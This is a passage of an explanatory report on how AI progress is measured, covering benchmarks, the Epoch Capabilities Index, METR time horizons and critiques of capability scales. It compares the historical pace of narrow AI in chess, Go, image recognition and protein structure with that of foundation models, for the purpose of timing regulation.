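# How fast foundation models advance compared with other kinds of AI, and what this means for the timing of regulation

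## What is being compared, and how is the pace of AI measured?

Foundation models are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be used for many different tasks. Chatbots, coding agents and image generators run on them. Politicians, researchers and companies often make two claims about foundation models. One is that they improve faster than earlier kinds of AI, which engineers designed for a single task. The other is that they improve so fast that regulators cannot foresee what the next model will do and therefore cannot write rules in time.

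Both claims are about the speed of AI progress, which researchers measure in several ways that were never meant to agree. Much of the argument about whether AI is advancing rapidly or slowing down comes from treating one measure as if it were another.

### Foundation models and narrow AI

The term "foundation model" comes from a 2021 Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which applies it to any model trained on broad data that users can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of the report's examples was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Given only a plain written instruction, GPT-3 could do a passable job on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. EU law calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models".

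Narrow AI means a system built and trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is a chess engine, which can beat any living grandmaster but cannot summarise the game.

A regulator could distinguish foundation models from other kinds of AI by looking at the breadth of the training data and the range of tasks the model can serve, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests. For example, a crawl of the public web is much broader than a set of weather records, and a language model has a much wider range of uses than a model that only generates music. The paper concedes that breadth is hard to define precisely.

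The line between foundation models and other kinds of AI has also moved since then. Foundation models began with text, and many now read images, write and run code, and control robots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts models that work with images, audio and robotic actions as general-purpose AI, and excludes self-driving cars as narrow systems. A robot arm controlled by a multimodal model is therefore general-purpose AI and a self-driving car is not, although both turn camera images into movements. This complicates any comparison of pace, because when a robot improves after its makers put a foundation model in it, the gain could be counted under either category.

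### Why a regulator needs a forecast

The legal scholar Gary Marchant helped to popularise the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. David Collingridge had described a related problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody knows its effects, but by the time the effects are plain it is hard to steer because firms, users and infrastructure depend on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, describes much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early can entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

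Slow rule-making makes the dilemma worse. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum complains that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop. If a binding rule takes as long, a regulator who waits until the harm is visible will get the rule four or five years later. The regulator can shorten that delay only by starting work before the harm appears, which means acting on a forecast. That forecast has to be based on a trend in some measure of AI progress.

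### Benchmark scores and the ceiling problem

The usual measure of AI progress is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks are concrete, anyone can rerun them, and a score of 80% means the same thing this year as last year. But each benchmark is informative only over a limited range of ability. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Either score alone would have given a misleading picture of GPT-4's mathematical ability.

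A benchmark saturates when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. That is shorter than the development time of the risk-management standard, so a standard that relied on one named benchmark could easily be completed after the benchmark had stopped being useful. A benchmark also can't distinguish systems when it is too hard for all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

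With a fixed number of questions, a test that covers a wider range of ability measures each level less precisely. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive, but only to abilities near that level. If the questions span a wide range of difficulty, few of them sit at any one level, so the results there are noisy.

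A formula from educational testing, known as item response theory, makes the ceiling problem exact:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula to put maths tests on one scale, and fixes a reference question at a = 1 and b = 0. In a hypothetical example, four models, each one unit of ability above the last, attempt that question and then a harder one with b = 3.

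| Ability θ | Chance of success, b = 0 | Gain on previous model | Chance of success, b = 3 | Gain on previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 5% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 50% | 23 points |

Both halves of the table show the same models, with the same steps in ability between them. Progress seems to slow on the easy question and speed up on the hard one only because the questions differ in difficulty. In the formula, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on either question. A flattening benchmark curve is therefore very weak evidence that AI progress has stalled, and a steepening one is equally weak evidence that it is accelerating sharply.

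### The human range, compute and price

One way around the ceiling is to record dates instead of scores, noting when a system first matched a human novice, when it first beat the best human, and how many years passed between the two. This works in chess, image recognition and translation, which makes it one of the few measures that apply to both narrow AI and foundation models. It doesn't measure progress beyond the best human, and the results depend on which humans are used for comparison. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to fix issues in its own code, so a system could overtake one group long before the other. The width of the human range also varies from skill to skill for reasons that have to do with people. In an essay on AI measurement, Gregory Lewis imagines a bat scientist who finds human vision astonishing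 and human biosonar atrocious.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Because it is a count with a true zero, ratios between models are meaningful. Amodei and Hernandez found that it doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, according to the history of AI forecasting in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Developers can also estimate it before training starts, which helps a regulator who wants notice. But compute is only an input to training, and it misses nearly everything that users care about. Two models with equal compute can differ widely because one has better data or better methods, and the number of operations does not show which one does.

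Researchers can measure improvements in methods by fixing a result, such as a given score on a given test, and tracking how much compute it takes to reach that result each year. The fall in that amount is algorithmic progress. This measure is also a ratio of physical quantities and requires no theory of intelligence. However, it covers only levels of performance that some model has already reached, so it does not measure new abilities. Gains in efficiency also do not translate into equal gains in ability. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the compute, the new method would not necessarily produce a model ten times as capable when given the full amount.

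The price of a fixed result is the same idea measured in dollars. It combines the effects of better chips, better methods and competition between suppliers into the one figure that a hospital or a fraudster pays, so it tracks how quickly an ability spreads from a few well-funded users to everyone else. That spread may matter more to a regulator than the frontier does. Like the previous measure, price misses new abilities. It can also make progress look faster than it is when a company sells below cost for a while.

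### One number from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to keep the concreteness of benchmarks while avoiding their ceilings. Ho and colleagues, who set out the method, treat each benchmark as a single exam question. They write the expected score of model m on benchmark b as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the formula above with different letters. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original fit covered 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores.

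The index can compare two models that were given different tests if other models were given both. In the small sample of scores that Epoch AI publishes to explain the index, Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, has a score on the school-level problems (17%) but not on the competition problems. GPT-5, from 2025, has a score on the competition problems (87%) but not on the school-level ones. GPT-4 scored 92% on the school-level problems and 1% on the competition problems, which shows how much harder the competition problems are. The fit can then place all three models on one scale, at about 98 for Llama 2-7B, 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5.

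Those figures have no meaning alone, because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty fits the data equally well, as does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing the slopes by it. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper's units, GPT-5 scored about 2.6. Epoch AI still holds that the scale is linear, so a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150.

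The index also assumes that one number can represent everything a model does. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. Developers can also train towards popular tests, which inflates their models' scores. ECI can only rank foundation models against each other, not against narrow AI, because a model needs results on at least four of the index's benchmarks to get a score, and a chess engine cannot be tested on any of them.

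### The length of task an AI can finish

ECI's units are abstract, while METR measures AI progress in minutes of human work. METR's measure came out in March 2025, some months before the paper behind ECI. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs for the task. The later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues, describes how they measure time horizons.

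They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds: pick the shell script out of four file names. One of nine minutes asks for a bug fix in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one of eight hours asks for a large speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, more than 800 attempts in all, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Then they ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and recorded how often it succeeded. Success falls as human time rises, and they fitted a curve to the fall:

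P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and the fit gives h and β for each model. When t = h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

For a hypothetical model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 67% at half an hour, 50% at one hour, 33% at two hours and 20% at four. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

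Time horizons are appealing because people who have never seen a benchmark can understand "two seconds" for GPT-2 and "110 minutes" for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. They are also easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, stresses that the horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run on its own. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and was erratic on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The human times come from people new to the code, who are slower than staff who know it. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most paid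 work lacks, and horizons in other kinds of work can be many times shorter.

The estimates are rough as well. In early 2026 METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Some of the imprecision comes from the curve fitted to the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the next model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes. Although this could only improve the record of that model, Claude Opus 4.6, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length.

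The time-horizon measure is also becoming saturated. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than about 30 hours, few come near that, and the organisation warns that it cannot measure reliably above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Longer tasks cost more to write and to time, so extending the set becomes more expensive just as models reach its limit.

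### Lewis's objection: no scale has equal units

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (August 2026) argues that none of these measures can support the statements people most want to make with them, because AI capability has neither equal units nor a true zero. To say that progress is exponential, or that one release was a bigger leap than another, you need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of ability, just as every degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. To say that one model is "twice as capable" as another, you also need a true zero.

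The argument depends on two steps that readers tend to take at once. A test score measures something specific, such as skill at answering maths questions, and that skill is a proxy for what we care about, such as being good at maths. Both steps can be imprecise and still support a ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But the scores don't show that the first pupil is 50% better, because measuring the size of a difference requires both steps to be almost perfect, and they never are.

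Chess comes closest to an exception. A 100-point lead in Elo rating gives a player an expected score of about 64%, whether the opponent is strong or weak, and being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. Outside games, being good at a task is not the same as beating others at it. If one model outscores another on a coding contest 999 times in 1,000, it is the better coder, but there is no reason to call it a thousand times better.

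The criticism of ECI is that its equal units come from the assumed shape of the curve. Under the logistic function, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% is three. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with clipped ends, and Lewis reports that the two fit the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, so the data don't show which spacing is right. Lewis admits that the choice changes only the fine detail. The larger worry is that the tests change along with the models. Benchmark makers write tests that separate current models, and since 2024 they have written many more on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Over the same period, developers began to release reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. A speed-up that appears in both ECI and time horizon around that date might therefore be partly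 due to the change of tests. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and it is best taken as a reason not to treat the two graphs as independent evidence.

The time-horizon case is the most striking because it takes only subtraction to see the problem. METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If minutes of horizon were units of capability, the 426-minute gain between those two releases would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Taking logarithms avoids this absurd result and turns the exponential curve into a nearly straight line, like the one ECI shows. Ho and colleagues found that ECI-type scores predict the logarithm of time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. Lewis considers the calm-looking ECI graph and the alarming time-horizon graph essentially the same graph with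 different vertical axes.

Taking logarithms does not make the steps equal either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and estimated the relationship from the data instead. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Within that range, longer tasks are hardly harder for an AI, so a model could move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph. This supports Lewis more firmly than any analogy with school exams, because it comes from METR's own data. It also suggests that the problem is less hopeless than Lewis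 makes it, since uneven steps can be partly corrected if they can be estimated. Even the corrected scale would measure only success at METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in the horizon itself.

Thomas Kwa, who helped develop METR's method, had already said in January 2026 that the long-run slope matters and the exact horizon of any one model does not. Horizons range from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in any one of them barely changes the slope. Lewis's objection shows that AI doesn't necessarily get twice as good when the tasks it can do get twice as long, but it doesn't affect the slope itself.

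### Which comparisons survive

Models rank in roughly the same order when different benchmarks are used. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.97 between the two rankings across 118 model versions. The order of closely ranked models is less reliable, and METR itself sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

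A doubling time is meaningful when it measures a physical quantity or a sum of money, such as training compute, the compute needed for a fixed result, or the price of a fixed result. If one of these doubling times shortens, progress on that measure has really accelerated. Time horizon only partly qualifies. It is measured in minutes of human work, so "doubles every seven months" is meaningful for the tasks in METR's collection, but it can't be applied more widely until someone shows that other work behaves in the same way.

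The date on which a model crosses a fixed threshold is the measure least affected by the choice of scale, because it stays the same however the vertical axis is rescaled, as long as better results still rank above worse ones. For example, the date a program first beat the world chess champion does not depend on any theory of chess skill. The threshold has to be fixed in advance and has to matter in the world, which cannot be determined from an index. Lewis similarly advises policymakers to avoid the term "capability" where possible and argue about specific things such as security incidents, insurance premiums or unemployment.

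Capability scores cannot establish that one model is "twice as capable" as another. Nor can they establish that one release was a bigger leap than another, unless the gap is so large that the claim holds on every reasonable scale. A bend in a capability curve is not enough by itself to show that AI progress is accelerating or stalling. The slopes of different fields' scales can't be compared either, because there is no way to convert a year's gain in chess Elo into a year's gain in ECI points. To find out whether foundation models advance faster than chess programs or image classifiers did, we have to measure the years between fixed performance levels, or doublings of something countable.

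## How fast did earlier, single-purpose AI advance?

In 2020 AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and likely future of AI, counted the years programs took to get from beginner level to the level of the best people in several narrow tasks. Chess took about 49 years (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), while recognising objects in photographs took three.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
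|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The standard for the top human level differed from task to task. In chess, it was the highest-rated player in history. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. For StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses DeepMind's 5–0 win over a professional who apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. For photographs, the standard was one volunteer who had practised on a few hundred images.

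### Chess: half a century of steady gains

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Each extra move it looks ahead multiplies the number of positions. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, there would be 10,000 positions four moves ahead and a million six moves ahead. Programs therefore need to multiply their computing power to gain a fixed amount of playing strength.

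Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the progress of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average, and their computing power grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 extra points. At 38% a year, a tenfold increase takes about seven years, so on these figures computing power would account for roughly 34 of the 37.6 points gained annually.

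That share is probably too high. Thompson and colleagues compared ratings with computing power alone, but programmers' methods improved over the same decades, so they attribute to hardware some of the gains that came from better methods. They themselves cite an experiment indicating that a modern chess program would have played at world-champion level on an ordinary 1994 computer. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) found that chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and she attributed around half of that to hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a forum post about more recent engines, attributes 30–50% of the gains to hardware.

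IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 (Internet Chess Club, 2025), then won a famous rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Because one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall, AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka got a higher rating than any human had ever held.

Chess computers' ratings rose smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list between 1984 and 2018 and found none equal to ten years of normal progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years and came when the association moved to faster computers and added a strong new version of the chess program Rybka at the same time. Deep Blue's win, though a sudden public event, was therefore part of a trend that had been visible for decades. IBM's engineers had used that trend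 to plan their hardware, assuming that each tenfold increase in speed would add about 200 Elo points.

Chess programs are still improving, though no human can challenge them any more. Stockfish's developers describe version 18 of the free engine as stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. In tests against version 18, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 rating points, about as much as chess programs used to gain in a year.

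### Go: a stone a year, then AlphaGo

Looking ahead is much harder in Go than in chess. After each player has made one move, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has more than 130,000. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go.

Go players measure a gap in strength by how many extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start. Grace found that programs gained about one stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. In a series of prize matches against strong young players that ended in 2000, the handicap the best program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not fall over another three years.

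*Learning to Play* (2026) describes Go programs as stuck at the level of a strong amateur for years before AlphaGo, with experts expecting a program of grandmaster strength to take at least ten more years. Grace's data, which end in 2013, show little sign of a stall. Zen, one of the best programs of the time, still gained almost one rank a year on a public Go server between 2009 and 2013, so any stall was probably shorter than the usual account implies.

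Go programs then improved suddenly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015. It went on to beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that by October 2017 a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Thompson and colleagues put the average gain for Go programs since the 1970s at 84 points a year, so DeepMind made more than four years of average progress in about five months.

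More computing power was part of the reason. Thompson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much as Deep Blue. But across the history of computer Go, differences in computing power explain only 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess. New methods mattered more, first a search technique introduced in 2006 and then AlphaGo's neural networks, which learned to judge positions.

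The gap has not closed since. In 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, needed a handicap in an official match against the program KataGo, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

### Photographs: three years from novice to expert

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on it. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to, and failed if all five were wrong. The best program in 2010 failed on 28.2% of the photographs, and in 2011 every team's program failed on at least a quarter. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate to 16.4%, and a variant of it reached 15.3%. By 2015 the best network had an error rate of 4.5%.

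To compare AI with human performance, AI Impacts had five untrained people try the task for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020). Their median error rate was 19%. The expert level came from an earlier experiment, in which the better of two trained volunteers got 5.1% of 1,500 photographs wrong. AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012, and its successors passed the expert level in 2015.

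The contrast between 49 years for chess and three for image recognition partly reflects a weak human benchmark, because hardly anyone practises labelling photographs, while people devote their lives to chess. But image recognition also advanced faster once it got going. As a rough check, the ratings AI Impacts quotes put a beginner at about 800 Elo and an average player at about 1,500. At 38 to 50 points a year, chess programs would have needed 14 to 19 years to get from beginner to average.

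Progress had been slow before that as well. LeNet, a pioneering image-recognition network, dates from 1998, so the field spent at least 14 years below the level of an untrained person. AlexNet relied on an existing idea. In an email that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Yann LeCun called its method "my good old convolutional net" and credited the result to very efficient use of graphics chips, which let the team train a model in about a week on one machine and try many variations. He also wrote that the whole field was stunned.

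The size of the jump depends on how progress is measured. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares it with the pace of the two previous contests and estimates it at three years of progress by the error rate, four by the logarithm of the error rate and six by the inverse. These estimates are imprecise because there were only two years of earlier data, but by all three measures one contest entry delivered several years of progress at once.

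Progress on ImageNet slowed after 2015, when little error was left to remove. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists ImageNet among the long-running benchmarks on which AI meets or exceeds human performance.

### Speech and protein structure

Grace's 2013 report describes speech recognition just before it began to improve rapidly. It cites the speech researcher Roger K. Moore, who in 2012 thought that progress was slowing and that error rates in conversational speech were levelling off at 20–50%. Each equal drop in word errors required multiplying the amount of training data. An extrapolation from 2003 implied that a program would need between 600,000 hours (about 68 years) and 10 million hours of recordings to transcribe news broadcasts perfectly.

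The plateau did not last. Within several years, Stanford's AI index rated the best systems equal to people at recognizing speech, according to Veritone, a company that sells AI software. This evidence is thinner than for chess or ImageNet, and matching people on test recordings is a limited achievement. Grace had warned that although speech recognition is easy to measure in particular conditions, the range of conditions in which it works well is hard to measure. As of 2026, phones and meeting software routinely transcribe speech.

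CASP is a regular contest in predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. The organisers give out sequences whose shapes they have not yet published, and score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how well it matches the shape found in the laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaFold came first at CASP13 in 2018. Its successor, AlphaFold 2, reached a median score of about 92 at CASP14 in 2020, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. DeepMind has since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

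Thompson and colleagues tried to find out how much of this was due to computing power. They went through about 200 papers from the contests and found usable figures for only five systems. Among these, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 6.7 more points. Five systems are too few to separate the effect of more computing power from that of DeepMind's new methods.

### From 10% a year to a doubling every year

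The fields discussed so far are a biased sample because they are the famous ones. Grace's report covers a wider range, including several areas of computing that few people would call AI. Grace gathered contest results, rating lists and published records for problems where progress is easy to measure, then subtracted the contribution of faster hardware where possible.

The rates varied widely. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem that engineers use to check chip designs, needed roughly 10% less time each year. That figure comes from about 190,000 run times recorded on fixed hardware in contests held every one or two years. Programs for mixed integer programming, which companies use for scheduling and planning, doubled in speed every year. At these rates, after ten years the logic programs would be almost three times as fast and the planning programs about a thousand times as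 fast. In most areas where Grace could separate the effects of algorithms and hardware, better algorithms contributed between 50% and 100% as much as better hardware.

The fastest rate is also the least trustworthy. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), who extended the planning-program data, point out that the person who designed the benchmark and did the analysis ran a company that sells such programs. Grace warns more generally that people write about problems that are improving quickly and that engineers work hardest on whatever a benchmark measures, so most of the figures are probably optimistic.

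Grace's report found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy in machine learning, with faster recent progress in some vision tasks. It quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that vision and language programs usually reached a plateau well below human ability and then improved very slowly. That was a fair summary of the previous decades, but it was already going out of date, since AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest the year before. By 2017 AI Impacts had added a note that machine learning had sped up since the report. Decades of slow progress had been poor evidence that the next few years would be slow.

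### The cost of repeating AlexNet

Error rates show when vision systems reached a new level of accuracy. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much less computation later systems needed to reach the same level. They trained public versions of later image networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, and counted the arithmetic operations. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs and each pass took half the computation.

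A 44-fold saving in seven years means the required compute halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, the original rate of Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient. Multiplied together, the two gains would have cut the cost of training a model to AlexNet's level by a factor of nearly 500.

The 44-fold saving in compute is sensitive to details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. The halving time would barely change, to about 17 months. A harder target on the same photographs also gave 17 months. In Go, AlphaZero matched an earlier DeepMind program with an eighth of the compute after one year, but that result came from a single laboratory and is weak evidence about a whole field.

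Like any measure of algorithmic progress, the factor of 44 doesn't include the advance that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown think such first-time advances are a larger part of progress than the later savings. They suggest that scaling up an older game-playing method to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. In its post on the research, OpenAI describes two stages, in which a new ability first takes a great deal of compute and refinements then greatly reduce the amount needed. ImageNet fits that description well. Accuracy rose sharply from 2012 to 2015, and the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy kept falling for years afterwards.

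### What a jump in one field did for the others

Single-purpose AI advanced slowly in chess and draughts, and in vision and speech before about 2012. It advanced quickly in vision between 2012 and 2015, in Go between 2015 and 2017, and in protein structure between 2018 and 2020. These jumps were large, but each system could do only its own task. AlphaGo could not label a photograph, and the Swedish chess ratings show no break in 2012 or 2016 to reflect the advances in vision and Go.

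Methods developed for one task could be reused for others. Neural networks trained on graphics chips were applied first to photographs and later to Go, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master Go and chess, though it was trained separately for each. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes that AlphaGo was a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. But each new use still required people to collect new data, train a new system and test it.

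Eye screening shows how long AI could take to reach expert level. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that doctors diagnose from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* dates the first automatic system to 1996. It caught 88% of cases, more than the average specialist, but wrongly flagged about 16% of healthy eyes, compared with about 5% for specialists. A neural network from Google reached expert level in late 2016, four years after AlexNet. Johnson says reaching that level took around ten years, although the two dates are twenty years apart.

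US regulators cleared the first such product in 2018, after a trial with 900 patients, according to Retinal Physician. Several are now in use, though in a trial in Thailand the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality. The first clearance came six years after AlexNet's win, and regulators had one product to examine, with one stated use and a trial designed to test it.

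## How fast have language and generative models advanced, and is the pace rising?

In 2018, the year of that first eye-screening clearance, most language software was also narrow. A company that wanted to translate documents, sort customer reviews and answer questions needed a separate system for each job. That year OpenAI released the first GPT and Google released BERT. Both networks learned from a large amount of ordinary text and then needed little extra training to do many language tasks. By November 2026 the successors of GPT could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person about a week.

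### Benchmarks that models outgrew

GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, came out in April 2018. The first GPT scored about 73 out of 100 on it. People without special training score about 87, and models passed that score in the summer of 2019. By 2020 the best scores were around 90, and researchers had moved on to a harder version.

MMLU, a test released in September 2020, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. GPT-3 got 44% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023, and by 2024 several models were near 90%. Their scores had little room to rise further, because some of the official answers are wrong.

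SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. To solve one, a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. When OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, its GPT-4o model solved 33%. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

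The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for computers. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. The third version puts models in unfamiliar, game-like environments where they must work out the rules. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

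By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In another post, he gives a score of 79% with the standard set-up for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

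| Benchmark | Published | Early score | Later score | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 73 | about 90 (2020) | about 2 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | about 90% (2024) | about 4 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | about 80% (late 2025) | 1½ to 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | 95.8% (November 2026) | under 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 79% standard, 100% adapted (November 2026) | 8 months so far |

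The last column does not prove that progress is accelerating, because the oldest benchmark in the table lasted about as long as SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark tends to last longer if its makers set it further beyond what current models can do. ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence of speed because models started near the bottom of its scale and covered most of it in eight months. However, the same model's score on ARC-AGI-3 differs by 30 points between two set-ups, so the date of saturation depends partly on what help the testers allow.

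### Images and video

Image generators improved very quickly at first. A common measure, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The distance fell by more than half in 16 months, from 17.9 for OpenAI's DALL-E in January 2021 to 7.3 for Google's Imagen in May 2022, according to Saharia and colleagues' 2022 paper on Imagen.

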